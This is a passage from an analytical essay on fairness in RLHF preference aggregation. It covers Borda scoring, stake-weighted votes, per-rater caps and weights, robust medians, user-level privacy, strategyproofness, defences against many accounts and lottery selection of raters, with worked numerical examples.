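Balancing the data by prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives Carla even more influence here because nobody else judged her prompts. A developer could instead try to give each person the same chance of changing the result. Carla decides 80 prompts by herself, while each of the others judges a single prompt with 19 other people. Assigning everyone to the same number of three-person panels would equalise their chances, at least if everyone chose by coin toss.

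Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl propose another standard in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-Making*, under which each person may impose the same total burden on the rest of society. Someone who wanted answers that nearly everyone else disliked would reach that limit sooner than someone whose preferences bothered nobody.

### Equal weights and unequal results

With three or more options, voting rules that treat all voters equally can still choose different winners. May's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only two options. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each choose a different winner.

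Pooling comparisons amounts to using one of those three, the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is its average support against the other answers:

Borda(a) = average, over the other answers b, of the share of people who prefer a to b

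The theorem is that r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b), where r is the reward model's score and Borda is an answer's actual average chance of winning. When the loss is as small as possible, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank answers in the same order as Borda does.

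The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) also cites an analysis that finds RLHF respects majority preferences if each comparison has only one rater.

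Suppose 60 people in 100 rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Support against A | Support against B | Support against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward even though 60 people like A best. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours answers with broad support over divisive ones, and that critics have long accused it of rewarding blandness. Here it helps the 40 people who would otherwise get their least favourite answer. They lose that protection if the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair before training. Training then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is the Copeland rule, and A wins.

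The larger group can also remove the protection by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences under Borda. If the 60 people pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50 percent, so A would win with 60 percent. Raters would need to know a lot about one another's preferences to do this reliably.

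Some disagreements don't fit any single set of scores. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which two-thirds of judgments favour the first answer over the second, two-thirds favour the second over the third, and two-thirds favour the third over the first. Each answer has a Borda score of 50 percent, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair.

Borda can favour a compromise only if one is among the answers being ranked. Suppose 100 people judge the same ten pairs of answers on subjects such as religion and family life. On every pair, the same 60 people prefer one answer and the other 40 prefer the alternative. With only two answers to rank, Borda gives the same result as majority rule, so the 60 get the answer they prefer all ten times.

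The two scores differ by only ln(60/40), or about 0.41, but reinforcement learning can widen this lead, as it did Carla's. With a penalty of 0.1, weaker than the 0.5 in her case, a model that at first gave both answers equally often would in theory end up giving the bloc's answer 98 percent of the time.

When 100 people vote on ten prompts and 60 of them win each time, there are 600 wins in total. If the majority changes from prompt to prompt, everyone could win six times, but if it is a fixed bloc, 60 people win every time and 40 never do. Each person has one vote per prompt in both cases, and Penrose's measure of voting power would rate everyone equally because it assumes that people vote independently. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that strict majority rule conflicts with political equality, and that the majoritarian view of democracy can't explain the inequality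 persistent minorities face because it overlooks the power of numbers.

A developer could use each side's answer in proportion to its support. It could also ask how much each of the ten questions matters to the people who disagree about it.

### Should influence follow stakes?

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on everyone's comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

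Suppose information about the grants harms each of 80 users by one unit and benefits each of the other 20 by ten. If everyone has equal influence, the 80 outvote the 20 and the chatbot leaves the information out, although including it would do 200 units of good and 80 of harm. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank answers by their average benefit.

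Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the 20 students more power. They argue that people's power over any decision should be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much it affects their interests. They define interests in terms of human flourishing, so feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself entitle someone to more power. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, they argue, Christiano's own principle of equal consideration supports unequal power, because equal votes let people with little at stake outvote those with a lot at stake.

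They also prove that stakes can serve as voting weights. When a group chooses between options x and y, each person's weight is

weight = |f(interests under x) − f(interests under y)|

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of f. If f leaves each person's interests unchanged, the students win by 200 to 80. A developer could also choose an f that gives extra weight to gains for badly off people. The vote is still necessary because stakes measure how much a decision matters to people, not which option they favour.

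The argument is closely related to the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighting votes in proportion to how much each decision affects each person, on the grounds that people should be able to shape their own lives. For example, three people might face three decisions, each of which matters enormously to one of them and hardly at all to the other two. If the other two are mildly opposed each time, everyone loses on the issue they care about most under equal votes, but wins on it under proportional weights.

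People's stakes vary from one question to the next, so those who receive online abuse would have a strong claim to extra influence over how a chatbot handles requests to write insults, but not over how it formats recipes.

Hours of use are a poor measure of how much a chatbot's answers matter to someone, so heavy users have a weaker claim to extra influence than it may seem. Someone who works with a chatbot all day has a real stake in its reliability, but a parent who asks one question a year, about a child's medicine, may have more to lose from a bad answer. Weighting people by use would also favour those with free time or a paid subscription.

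Non-users can have large stakes too, such as job applicants whose applications an employer summarises with a chatbot. A developer that relies on users' ratings gives these people no influence. Conitzer and colleagues add that some of those affected, such as small children, may need others to represent them.

### Who measures the stakes?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use a theory of social justice to measure how much each person has at stake. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, so building one theory into the voting weights settles in advance a question that people should decide together. Measuring stakes precisely could also invade raters' privacy, because a developer might need to know their incomes, health or religion. The developer would also have an interest in finding that its critics had little at stake.

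Asking people to report their own stakes encourages them to exaggerate. If each of the 80 users who disliked reading about Pell Grants claimed to lose ten units instead of one, their side would win by 800 to 200. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, a weighted majority vote is no easier to manipulate than an ordinary one, but this doesn't stop people from exaggerating their stakes to get more weight beforehand.

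One way to discourage exaggeration is to give everyone the same total voting power and let people divide it among decisions. Angell and Huseby discuss a version of this idea from the political theorists Goodin and Tanasoca. In the ten-prompt example, suppose each person has ten points. If the 60 people in the bloc spread theirs evenly, they put 60 points on each prompt. The other 40 could each put two points on each of the five prompts that matter most to them, for a total of 80 points per prompt, and win all five. But the bloc could respond by concentrating its own points. Angell and Huseby also object that the scheme treats equal shares of power as valuable in themselves, whatever the decisions do to people's lives.

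Equal weights avoid these disputes because nobody has to judge whose interests matter more. That is a large part of their appeal to people who think equality should be public. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default, with exceptions where stakes are plainly unequal. For example, a developer might announce that people who have experienced online abuse will hold half the places on a panel about harassment. Outsiders could understand and challenge that rule much more easily than a secret score for each rater's stake.

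### Choosing the proportions

Jury learning is a way to put such rules into practice. Gordon, Patel and colleagues developed it in *Jury Learning* (2022) to classify online comments as toxic or harmless. A practitioner, such as a website's moderator, first decides the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system learns to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. It then draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts their verdicts and takes the median.

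When the researchers asked online moderators to design juries, the moderators included non-white people at 2.9 times their share in a large existing dataset, and non-binary people at 31.5 times their share. Ten of the 16 moderators said they prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. On average, their juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's on about 14 percent of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about those comments 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the rest.

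The method does not guarantee that the chosen proportions are fair. Gordon and colleagues warn that a practitioner could exclude a relevant group or fill a jury with racists, and that a platform could use juries to escape blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing each jury's composition so that people can challenge it.

Reserving jury seats for a group can also make individuals' influence very unequal. Suppose a dataset contains 10 people from a small group and 10,000 others, and the group gets one of 12 seats. Each of its members then has a 1 in 10 chance of sitting on a given jury, while everyone else has a chance of about 1 in 900. The group's stakes may justify its seat, but the developer would still be relying on very few people's opinions to fill it. Recruiting more members of the group would reduce the problem.

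Other methods build protection for groups into the training of chatbots. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) found that, in an experiment on writing film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF served a minority poorly unless the minority supplied about 20 percent of the data. Its own method did better by also learning preferences that groups share. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that separating groups' preferences during reward modelling cut the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points in a controlled test. These methods protect groups rather than individuals, so one person who gives a lot of feedback could still dominate their group.

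### Does a private company owe anyone a vote?

One could object that a chatbot is a private product, so its developer may ask whomever it likes for feedback and weight the answers however it wants. Similarly, a restaurant doesn't let the public vote on its menu, and customers who dislike the food can eat elsewhere.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that leaving is often a poor substitute for having a say. Leaving can work for large, anonymous groups whose interests are simple to satisfy, but it conveys little about what people want. Someone who cancels a subscription doesn't tell the developer which answers were wrong or what would have been better. Non-users can't cancel anything, and an employee may have to use whichever chatbot her employer chose.

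Leaving also requires a real alternative. The models that Zhang and colleagues compared all tended towards secular answers, so a traditional religious user who switched between them might have found little difference.

The size of a chatbot's audience also matters, because a popular chatbot can affect how millions of people learn about politics, health and one another. The few people who control it then have the kind of power over others that Kolodny finds objectionable, even if every customer signed up freely.

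These replies don't show that companies must put every decision to a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would extend their principle to ordinary firms, families and religions, which many people will find excessive. They also acknowledge that a libertarian could reconcile the principle with undemocratic associations by prioritizing people's freedom to join them. The case for giving the public a say is weak for a small company's customer-service bot, or for whether a chatbot sounds cheerful, but much stronger when a widely used model handles politically divisive questions and people have few alternatives.

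## How can training limit what one person can do?

A developer can limit Carla's influence without stopping her from working by changing how training uses her 80 comparisons. The mildest methods change how many comparisons count and how much weight each one gets. Stronger methods cap how much one person's feedback can change the result, even if that person is the only judge of an answer or is trying to manipulate the model.

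### Caps and weights

A cap limits how many comparisons the developer uses from each person. With a cap of ten, the developer uses only ten of Carla's 80 comparisons for style A, along with the other people's 20 for style B, and the predicted probability of preferring A falls from 80 percent to 33 percent. Caps are easy to explain and check, but this one discards 70 comparisons that Carla may have made carefully. The developer should choose which ten to keep at random so that staff can't select the ones they agree with.

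Alternatively, the developer can keep everything and divide each person's part of the loss by m, the number of comparisons that person made:

loss = Σ over people (1/m) × Σ over that person's comparisons log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

All of Carla's comparisons together now count as much as one comparison from anyone else. A's score minus B's is now ln(1/20) ≈ −3.0, down from 1.39 under pooling, and the predicted probability of preferring A falls to 5 percent.

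The price is less precision. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for how many equally weighted observations would be as precise as a weighted sample:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Each of Carla's comparisons has a weight of 1/80 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the effective sample size is 21² ÷ 20.0125, or about 22 comparisons.

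| Treatment of the data | Carla's total weight (the others have 20) | Predicted probability of preferring A | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| Cap of ten comparisons | 10 | 33% | 30 |
| Dividing by the square root of m | 8.9 | 31% | 40 |
| Dividing by m | 1 | 5% | 22 |

Dividing by the square root of m is a compromise. Extra work still adds influence, but each additional piece adds less. In this example, it gives Carla about the same influence as a cap of ten would, while preserving more information.

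The fall from 100 to 22 overstates the loss if the developer wants to know what people in general prefer. Kish's formula treats comparisons as independent, but Carla's 80 mostly repeat one person's opinion. The loss is more serious if she judged 80 different questions and knows a lot about them. Dividing by m also means that a careless click from someone who made one comparison counts as much as all 80 of Carla's careful comparisons.

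Caps and weights do little to limit one person's influence on a prompt that only they judged. If Carla alone compared two answers, the loss for that pair is (1/80) log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is her preferred answer's score minus the other's. This loss falls as g rises, as it would with a weight of 1, so her preferred answer still gets the higher score. A smaller weight matters only if something else in training lowers g, such as other people's judgments of similar answers.

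Such prompts are common because the feedback covers only a small fraction of possible comparisons. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward model must generalise from these comparisons to new answers, new prompts and people who gave no feedback. Carla's single judgment can therefore affect answers that nobody has judged.

### Correcting for emphatic and lenient raters

When raters score answers instead of choosing between them, the way they use the scale also affects their influence. Suppose one person scores two answers 0 and 100, and another, who disagrees, scores them 55 and 45. The averages are 27.5 and 72.5, so the first person's preferred answer wins easily. That person may feel more strongly, or may just tend to give extreme scores.

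Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a correction for these habits. It assumes that a person's score for an answer is

score = α × r + β + noise

where r is the reward model's score. The slope α is high for people who spread their scores widely, and the offset β is high for lenient people. Estimating both separately for each person is unreliable when someone has given few scores, so PEBS uses partial pooling, which blends each person's own estimate with the average for everyone:

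blended estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average

ω = τ² ÷ (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much raters really differ, and V is the uncertainty in the estimate for a given rater. Suppose a rater's scores seem to be 20 points more lenient than average, and τ² and V are both 100. Then ω is one half, and PEBS treats her as 10 points more lenient. If she gave four times as many scores, V would fall to 25, ω would rise to 0.8, and PEBS would treat her as 16 points more lenient.

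Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants who had each given at least six scores from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences supplied r. Raj measured how well each method predicted scores left out of the fitting.

| Adjustment | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| The same slope and offset for everyone | 25.5 |
| Separate estimates for each person, without blending | 23.7 |
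| PEBS | 23.3 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6 percent compared with using one adjustment for everyone. Correcting the offset alone reduced it by 7.5 percent, so differences in leniency explain most of the gain. The method's accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person preferred stayed at 68.3 percent, because shifting or stretching someone's scores doesn't change their order.

The correction improved predictions for 71.9 percent of people and worsened them for the rest. It needed at least five scores per person to beat the single adjustment. It also moves people with the fewest scores closest to the average, and Raj recommends checking whether this disadvantages minority raters. The method may not work with every model. In a related test that grouped scores by prompt instead of by rater, errors more than doubled with two of the four language models Raj tried.

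PEBS by itself doesn't reduce anyone's influence on the reward model, since it makes its adjustments after training. To stop emphatic raters from dominating, a developer would have to put everyone's scores on a common scale before training. That would also remove real differences in how strongly people feel, which matter if people with more at stake should have more influence.

### Giving everyone the same pull

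One person can easily manipulate an average. If nine people propose 0 and a tenth wants the average to be 1, she can get that by proposing 10. The average minimises the total squared distance from everyone's proposals, so a proposal's pull on the result grows with its distance from it.

The geometric median minimises the total distance instead:

result = the point z that minimises Σ ‖z − θᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is person i's proposal, which may be a list of numbers, such as the parameters of a reward model fitted to her feedback alone. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes each person as pulling the result towards her proposal with one unit of force, however far away it is. The result settles where the pulls cancel. The paper calls this fairness principle "one voter, one vote with a unit force". In the example above, the result stays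 at 0 whatever the tenth person proposes. No minority can move the result wherever it likes, even if its members work together.

The standard loss for reward models keeps the pull of each comparison below one unit, but 80 comparisons from one person can add up to a pull of almost 80 units. The unit-force principle applies the same limit to the total pull of each person's feedback.

This still doesn't solve the problem of the lone rater, because the median of one proposal is that proposal. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, studied votes on so many items that most people score only a few. They wanted a guarantee that removing any one person's scores would change each item's final score by at most a chosen amount, L:

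|score with person i − score without person i| ≤ L

They call this Lipschitz resilience. It means that five people acting together can move a score by at most 5L. Neither the average nor the ordinary median has this property, but a modified version, the quadratically regularised median, does:

score = the number z that minimises z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θᵢ|

The added term pulls a score of z towards zero with a force of z/L, while each person pulls it towards their own score with a force of 1. One person alone can therefore move the score at most L from zero. If L is 0.1 and everyone who scores an item gives it 1, the resulting score is 0.1 with one person, 0.5 with five and 1 with ten.

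This protection can disadvantage small groups. If only four people judge answers in a minority language and all of them rate an answer 1, its combined score is only 0.4, even though nobody disagrees. The method can't distinguish four honest people from four manipulators, so it limits the influence of both groups equally.

Allouah and colleagues built the modified median into an algorithm called Mehestan, which also corrects for people's different scales. It rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, then uses items that several people have scored to work out how far to stretch and shift them. Finally, it takes the modified median for each item. Each stage uses a limit of L/7, which keeps a person's combined effect within L.

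They prove that Mehestan is Lipschitz resilient and also recovers preferences that everyone shares, apart from the choice of scale, if two conditions hold. Any two people must have scored at least two items in common, with each of them giving the two items different scores. And more than N₀ people must have scored every item, where

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between two items' scores ÷ smallest gap)²

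The smallest gap excludes ties. Suppose everyone agrees that four items deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2. The largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so if L is 0.1, the guarantee holds only if more than 1,280 people score every item. Halving L doubles the requirement. In contrast, most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single rater.

That much participation guarantees success, but fewer people may suffice in practice. In simulations with 150 people and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 only slightly reduced accuracy when everyone was honest and improved it when some people were malicious. However, when people scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than a simpler method that rescaled each person's scores separately and took the ordinary median. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can always recover a majority's preferences when not everyone shares them.

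Mehestan scores a fixed list of items. A reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged, so extending Mehestan's guarantee to RLHF would take further work.

### Limiting influence through privacy

Methods that protect raters' privacy can also limit their influence. If nobody can tell from a finished model how Carla answered, her answers can't have changed it much. The standard way to make this precise is differential privacy. A training method M has user-level differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's feedback, and any set O of possible results,

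Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose δ is negligible and training without Carla's real answers has a 10 percent chance of producing a certain kind of model. Including her answers can raise that chance to at most 11 percent if ε is 0.1, and to at most 27 percent if ε is 1.

Many private versions of RLHF protect each comparison instead of each person. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses randomised response, which keeps a rater's choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise reverses it. When ε is 1, it keeps 73 percent of choices. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) protects the prompt and the answers as well as the choice, but only one comparison at a time. Under such a guarantee,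 someone who makes 80 comparisons can still have a large effect, because ε adds up across them.

Randomised response can protect all of a rater's choices together if the developer divides ε by the number of comparisons she made. The developer would then keep each of Carla's choices with a probability of 50.3 percent, which is almost a coin toss. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting error grows with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so more comparisons from each rater make the reward model worse.

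Their own method, AUP-RLHF, works out the direction in which each comparison pushes the reward model and averages these directions for each person. This has the same effect as dividing each person's loss by m. The method then removes outliers and adds enough random noise to hide any one person's average. If k people make m comparisons each and the reward model uses d features, they report an error bound proportional to

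d√d ÷ (ε × k × √m)

Under this bound, halving ε doubles the error unless the developer recruits twice as many people or collects four times as many comparisons from each. Zhang, Lei and colleagues also prove that any method with user-level privacy loses some accuracy in this way. In experiments on generating text with a particular sentiment and on summarising, AUP-RLHF did better than the other user-level methods they tested. But removing outliers could exclude people with unusual preferences, much as agreement filters do.

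### Can raters gain by lying?

Limiting a person's influence on a model doesn't guarantee that she will report her preferences honestly. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever other people report. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that once raters understand how their judgments will be combined, developers should treat them as strategic.

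The geometric median isn't strategyproof, meaning that a person can sometimes bring the result closer to what she wants by lying about her preferences. Her pull on the result has a fixed strength, but she can choose its direction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three people in which the result is up to 1.15 times as far from what one of them wants if she is honest as it is if she lies. They also prove that this ratio has no upper limit in general.

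The worst cases occur when people are polarised on one question and nearly agree on another. Suppose raters form two distant camps on politics but want about the same level of politeness. The camps' pulls cancel, so a small extra pull can move the result a long way on politics but hardly changes the politeness. Someone who cares about both can get a result closer to what she wants by exaggerating her politics. If everyone does this, the votes reflect little except the most divisive question. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the possible gain from exaggerating is usually small when there are many raters and their preferences are less lopsided.

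A developer could take the ordinary median separately for each feature, which is strategyproof for individuals. But the separate medians may not make sense in combination. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero. The geometric median would give each project a third of the budget.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two methods designed for raters with different preferences are open to manipulation: MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to help the worst-off group, and a method that maximises raters' average benefit. In one example, two raters each care about a different quality of an answer and nothing else.

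| Answer | Benefit to the first rater | Benefit to the second rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises the average benefit should choose A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second rater's favourite quality as much as the second rater likes it, their reports on it cancel out. Only the first quality then counts, so the method chooses B. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make this method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model.

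They also prove that, with k raters and no further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. With 20 raters, that is 5 percent. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can give a poor result, because the one person may want what everyone else dislikes, and the two options may both be nearly worthless.

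The prospects improve if the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently, which rules out cases like the shared budget. Under this assumption, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It estimates how much each person values each feature and takes the median for each feature. Because these estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most

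constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) ÷ m)

where κ depends on how well her comparisons cover the range of possible models. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof, but the incentive to lie shrinks as each person makes more comparisons.

The shortfall from the best model has two sources. One is the difference between the median and the average, which shrinks roughly as √(d/k) as the number of raters, k, increases. The other is error in estimating each person's preferences, which grows roughly as k√(d/m), where m is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the shortfall from using medians, but each rater must then make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the estimation error from growing. A developer with many occasional raters would struggle to get that many comparisons from each one.

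Medians also ignore how strongly people feel, so they wouldn't help the 20 students in the college grants example.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents pooling more favorably than these results do. It considers a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, on the same mix of prompts as in training, and assumes that people's preferences depend additively on a fixed set of features. On average, people then benefit from the model as much as if it picked a rater at random for each prompt and gave that rater's choice, with each rater's chance of being picked equal to her share of the comparisons. If raters always choose the answer they like better, nobody gains by lying, because a lie can only worsen the answers to prompts for which that rater would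 be picked.

A strategyproof method can still give people unequal influence. Carla would gain nothing by lying, but she would still decide 80 percent of the time. A developer could instead give each of the 21 people the same chance of deciding, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the average effect of such a lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes. Strategyproofness also depends on the model following the predicted probabilities. If reinforcement learning makes the model give the highest-scoring answer nearly every time, people can again gain by lying, as the 60 people did in the Borda example.

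In the worst case, a lottery of this kind loses almost all the benefit that the best model could provide, because a large majority with weak preferences can override a few people with strong ones. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in data on four subjects, including kidney allocation and the answers that 2,387 Community Alignment annotators preferred. Real disagreements may therefore be much less damaging than the worst cases in the proofs. These theoretical results don't show how often raters lie.

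### One person with many accounts

Every limit per person depends on knowing which feedback came from the same person. Suppose Carla opens 80 accounts and makes one comparison from each. Dividing by the number of comparisons per account changes nothing, so the predicted probability of preferring A returns to 80 percent. Caps fail for the same reason. Under Lipschitz resilience, she can move a score by 80L instead of L, and once she controls more than half the accounts, she can put the geometric median anywhere. The risk is greatest when developers learn from users' ratings, since almost anyone can open an account.

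Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones deserve wider recommendation, has a system designed to resist such attacks. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, report that it combines more than 190,000 comparisons from over 10,000 users. Some users receive full trust because their email addresses come from organisations that don't let one person open many accounts. An address at the World Health Organization would qualify, but one from the free provider Proton wouldn't. Other users need someone to vouch for them. A user's trust is

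trust = the smaller of 1 and (starting trust + 0.8 × Σ over vouchers (voucher's trust ÷ (5 + number of people they vouch for)))

Starting trust is 1 for people with an approved address and 0 for everyone else. If a fully trusted user vouches for one person, that person gains about 0.13. If she vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, their combined direct gain is less than 0.8. The fake accounts can also vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can never change the total trust on the platform by more than four times the trust she would have without those vouches.

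Solidago also gives partial voting rights to people without enough trust. For each video, it calculates an allowance of extra votes equal to 2 plus 10 percent of the total trust of the people who compared it. It then sets the highest minimum vote the allowance can cover, up to one full vote, and raises everyone below that minimum to it.

Suppose 20 fully trusted users and three untrusted newcomers publicly compare a video. Untrusted accounts can have up to 4 votes in total, so each newcomer gets a full vote. If an attacker adds 997 fake accounts, the 1,000 untrusted accounts share those 4 votes and get 0.004 each. The attacker can't outvote the trusted users, but the three honest newcomers lose almost all their influence.

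Tournesol favours well-connected people. Someone with an email address at a recognised institution starts with a full vote, while anyone else has no trust unless a chain of vouches links them to a user with such an address, however carefully they compare videos. People who have reason to fear retaliation are also at a disadvantage, because Tournesol halves the weight of comparisons that users keep private.

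A developer that pays its raters could check identity documents instead. That would make personal connections less important, but it would exclude people who lack suitable documents or can't safely reveal who they are.

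## Should everyone have an equal chance instead?

Caps, weights and medians divide influence among people who already give feedback, and do nothing for the far larger number whom no developer has asked. Suppose a million people want a say in how a chatbot answers, but the developer can pay only 100 raters. The developer could draw the 100 by lot, which would give everyone the same 1 in 10,000 chance, though the 999,900 people not drawn would still have no influence.

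### Can equal chances justify unequal influence?

Defenders of sortition, or choosing officials by lot, think everyone should have an equal chance. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues review the political theory behind this view in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021). Engelstad thought equal chances were the strongest argument for sortition. Stone argues that when people have equal claims to an office they can't all hold, only a random draw with equal chances treats those claims justly. A draw also stops whoever runs the selection from favouring friends or, in a developer's case, raters who share its views.

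Guerrero (2014), in *Against Elections*, argues that lotteries would be a better way to choose political officials than elections. His later book, *Lottocracy*, describes 20 national legislatures, each with 450 randomly chosen members and responsibility for one subject, such as health care. Part of the case for lotteries is about equality. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, summarise this part as the claim that elections favour people who stand out and can afford to get noticed, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of power.

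The obvious objection is that people who aren't drawn have no say. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a review of the book, points out that about 99.997 percent of citizens would have no direct influence over policy at any given time, whereas voters at least help choose which party governs. Landa and Pevnick add that everyone else would have to defer to the people drawn, with no formal way to hold them accountable.

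In another review, *Lottocracy*, Greene (2026) reports Guerrero's reply that a person would have roughly a 12 percent chance of serving at some point in life, which Guerrero considers more meaningful than a minuscule chance of swinging an election. (The national legislatures would take only 3,000 new members a year, so this figure must include many other bodies.) Guerrero adds that people could still protest, petition and organise. Greene answers that voting serves several purposes, including giving people an outlet for discontent, and that mass movements would have no obvious route to power.

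Guerrero's reply is weaker for chatbots. If a chatbot with 100 million users drew a new panel of 1,000 every month, a user's chance of serving within ten years would be about 0.1 percent. But the objection is weaker too, because nobody elects raters now, so a lottery would take no vote away from anyone. The objection would be stronger if a developer announced that "the public" had decided and the matter was closed. Landa and Pevnick want randomly chosen panels to inform officials without binding them. A developer that used a panel this way would be treating its members as sources of evidence, and would remain accountable for what it did with their advice.

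A fair draw also leaves many decisions to the organiser. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends a lottery for the right to vote but concedes that some versions would be very unappealing, depending on who decides what participants need to know, whether they are paid and whether they may refuse. A developer choosing raters by lottery would also have to limit how much work each person does, or a few could still supply most of the data.

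### Is willingness part of the draw?

Typically, only 2 to 5 percent of people invited to a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that debates public policy, are willing to take part, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). Organisers therefore invite a large random sample, then draw the panel from the volunteers, using quotas to correct for groups that volunteer less.

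Suppose half the people in a population care for a child or relative and half don't, and the developer wants 50 people from each group.

| | Non-carers | Carers |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Volunteer | 250 (5%) | 50 (1%) |
| Seats | 50 | 50 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 20% | 100% |
| An invited person's chance of a seat | 1% | 1% |

A non-carer who volunteers can complain that carers were five times as likely to get a seat. The developer can reply that everyone it invited had the same 1 percent chance. Flanigan and colleagues' 2020 method generalises this reply. If person i volunteers with probability qᵢ when invited, the method gives her a chance of a seat proportional to 1/qᵢ:

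chance for volunteer i = seats × (1/qᵢ) ÷ Σ over volunteers (1/qⱼ)

Here 1/q is 20 for non-carers and 100 for carers, and the sum is 250 × 20 + 50 × 100 = 10,000. With 100 seats, the formula gives non-carers who volunteer a 20 percent chance of a seat and carers who volunteer a 100 percent chance, as in the table. Carers volunteer less often but are more likely to get a seat when they do, so both groups have the same overall chance.

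But the 1 percent is an average across the carers, of whom 50 were certain of a seat and 4,950 had no chance of one. Saying that each had a 1 percent chance treats the decision to volunteer as a biased coin toss. This makes some sense before the invitations go out, when people may not know whether they will be free that month, but not for someone who would have to refuse every time. The 2021 paper acknowledges that this kind of equality depends on assuming people volunteer at random. Organisers would also have to estimate each person's probability of volunteering from characteristics such as age and education, which can't show whether a carer has anyone else to look after her father.

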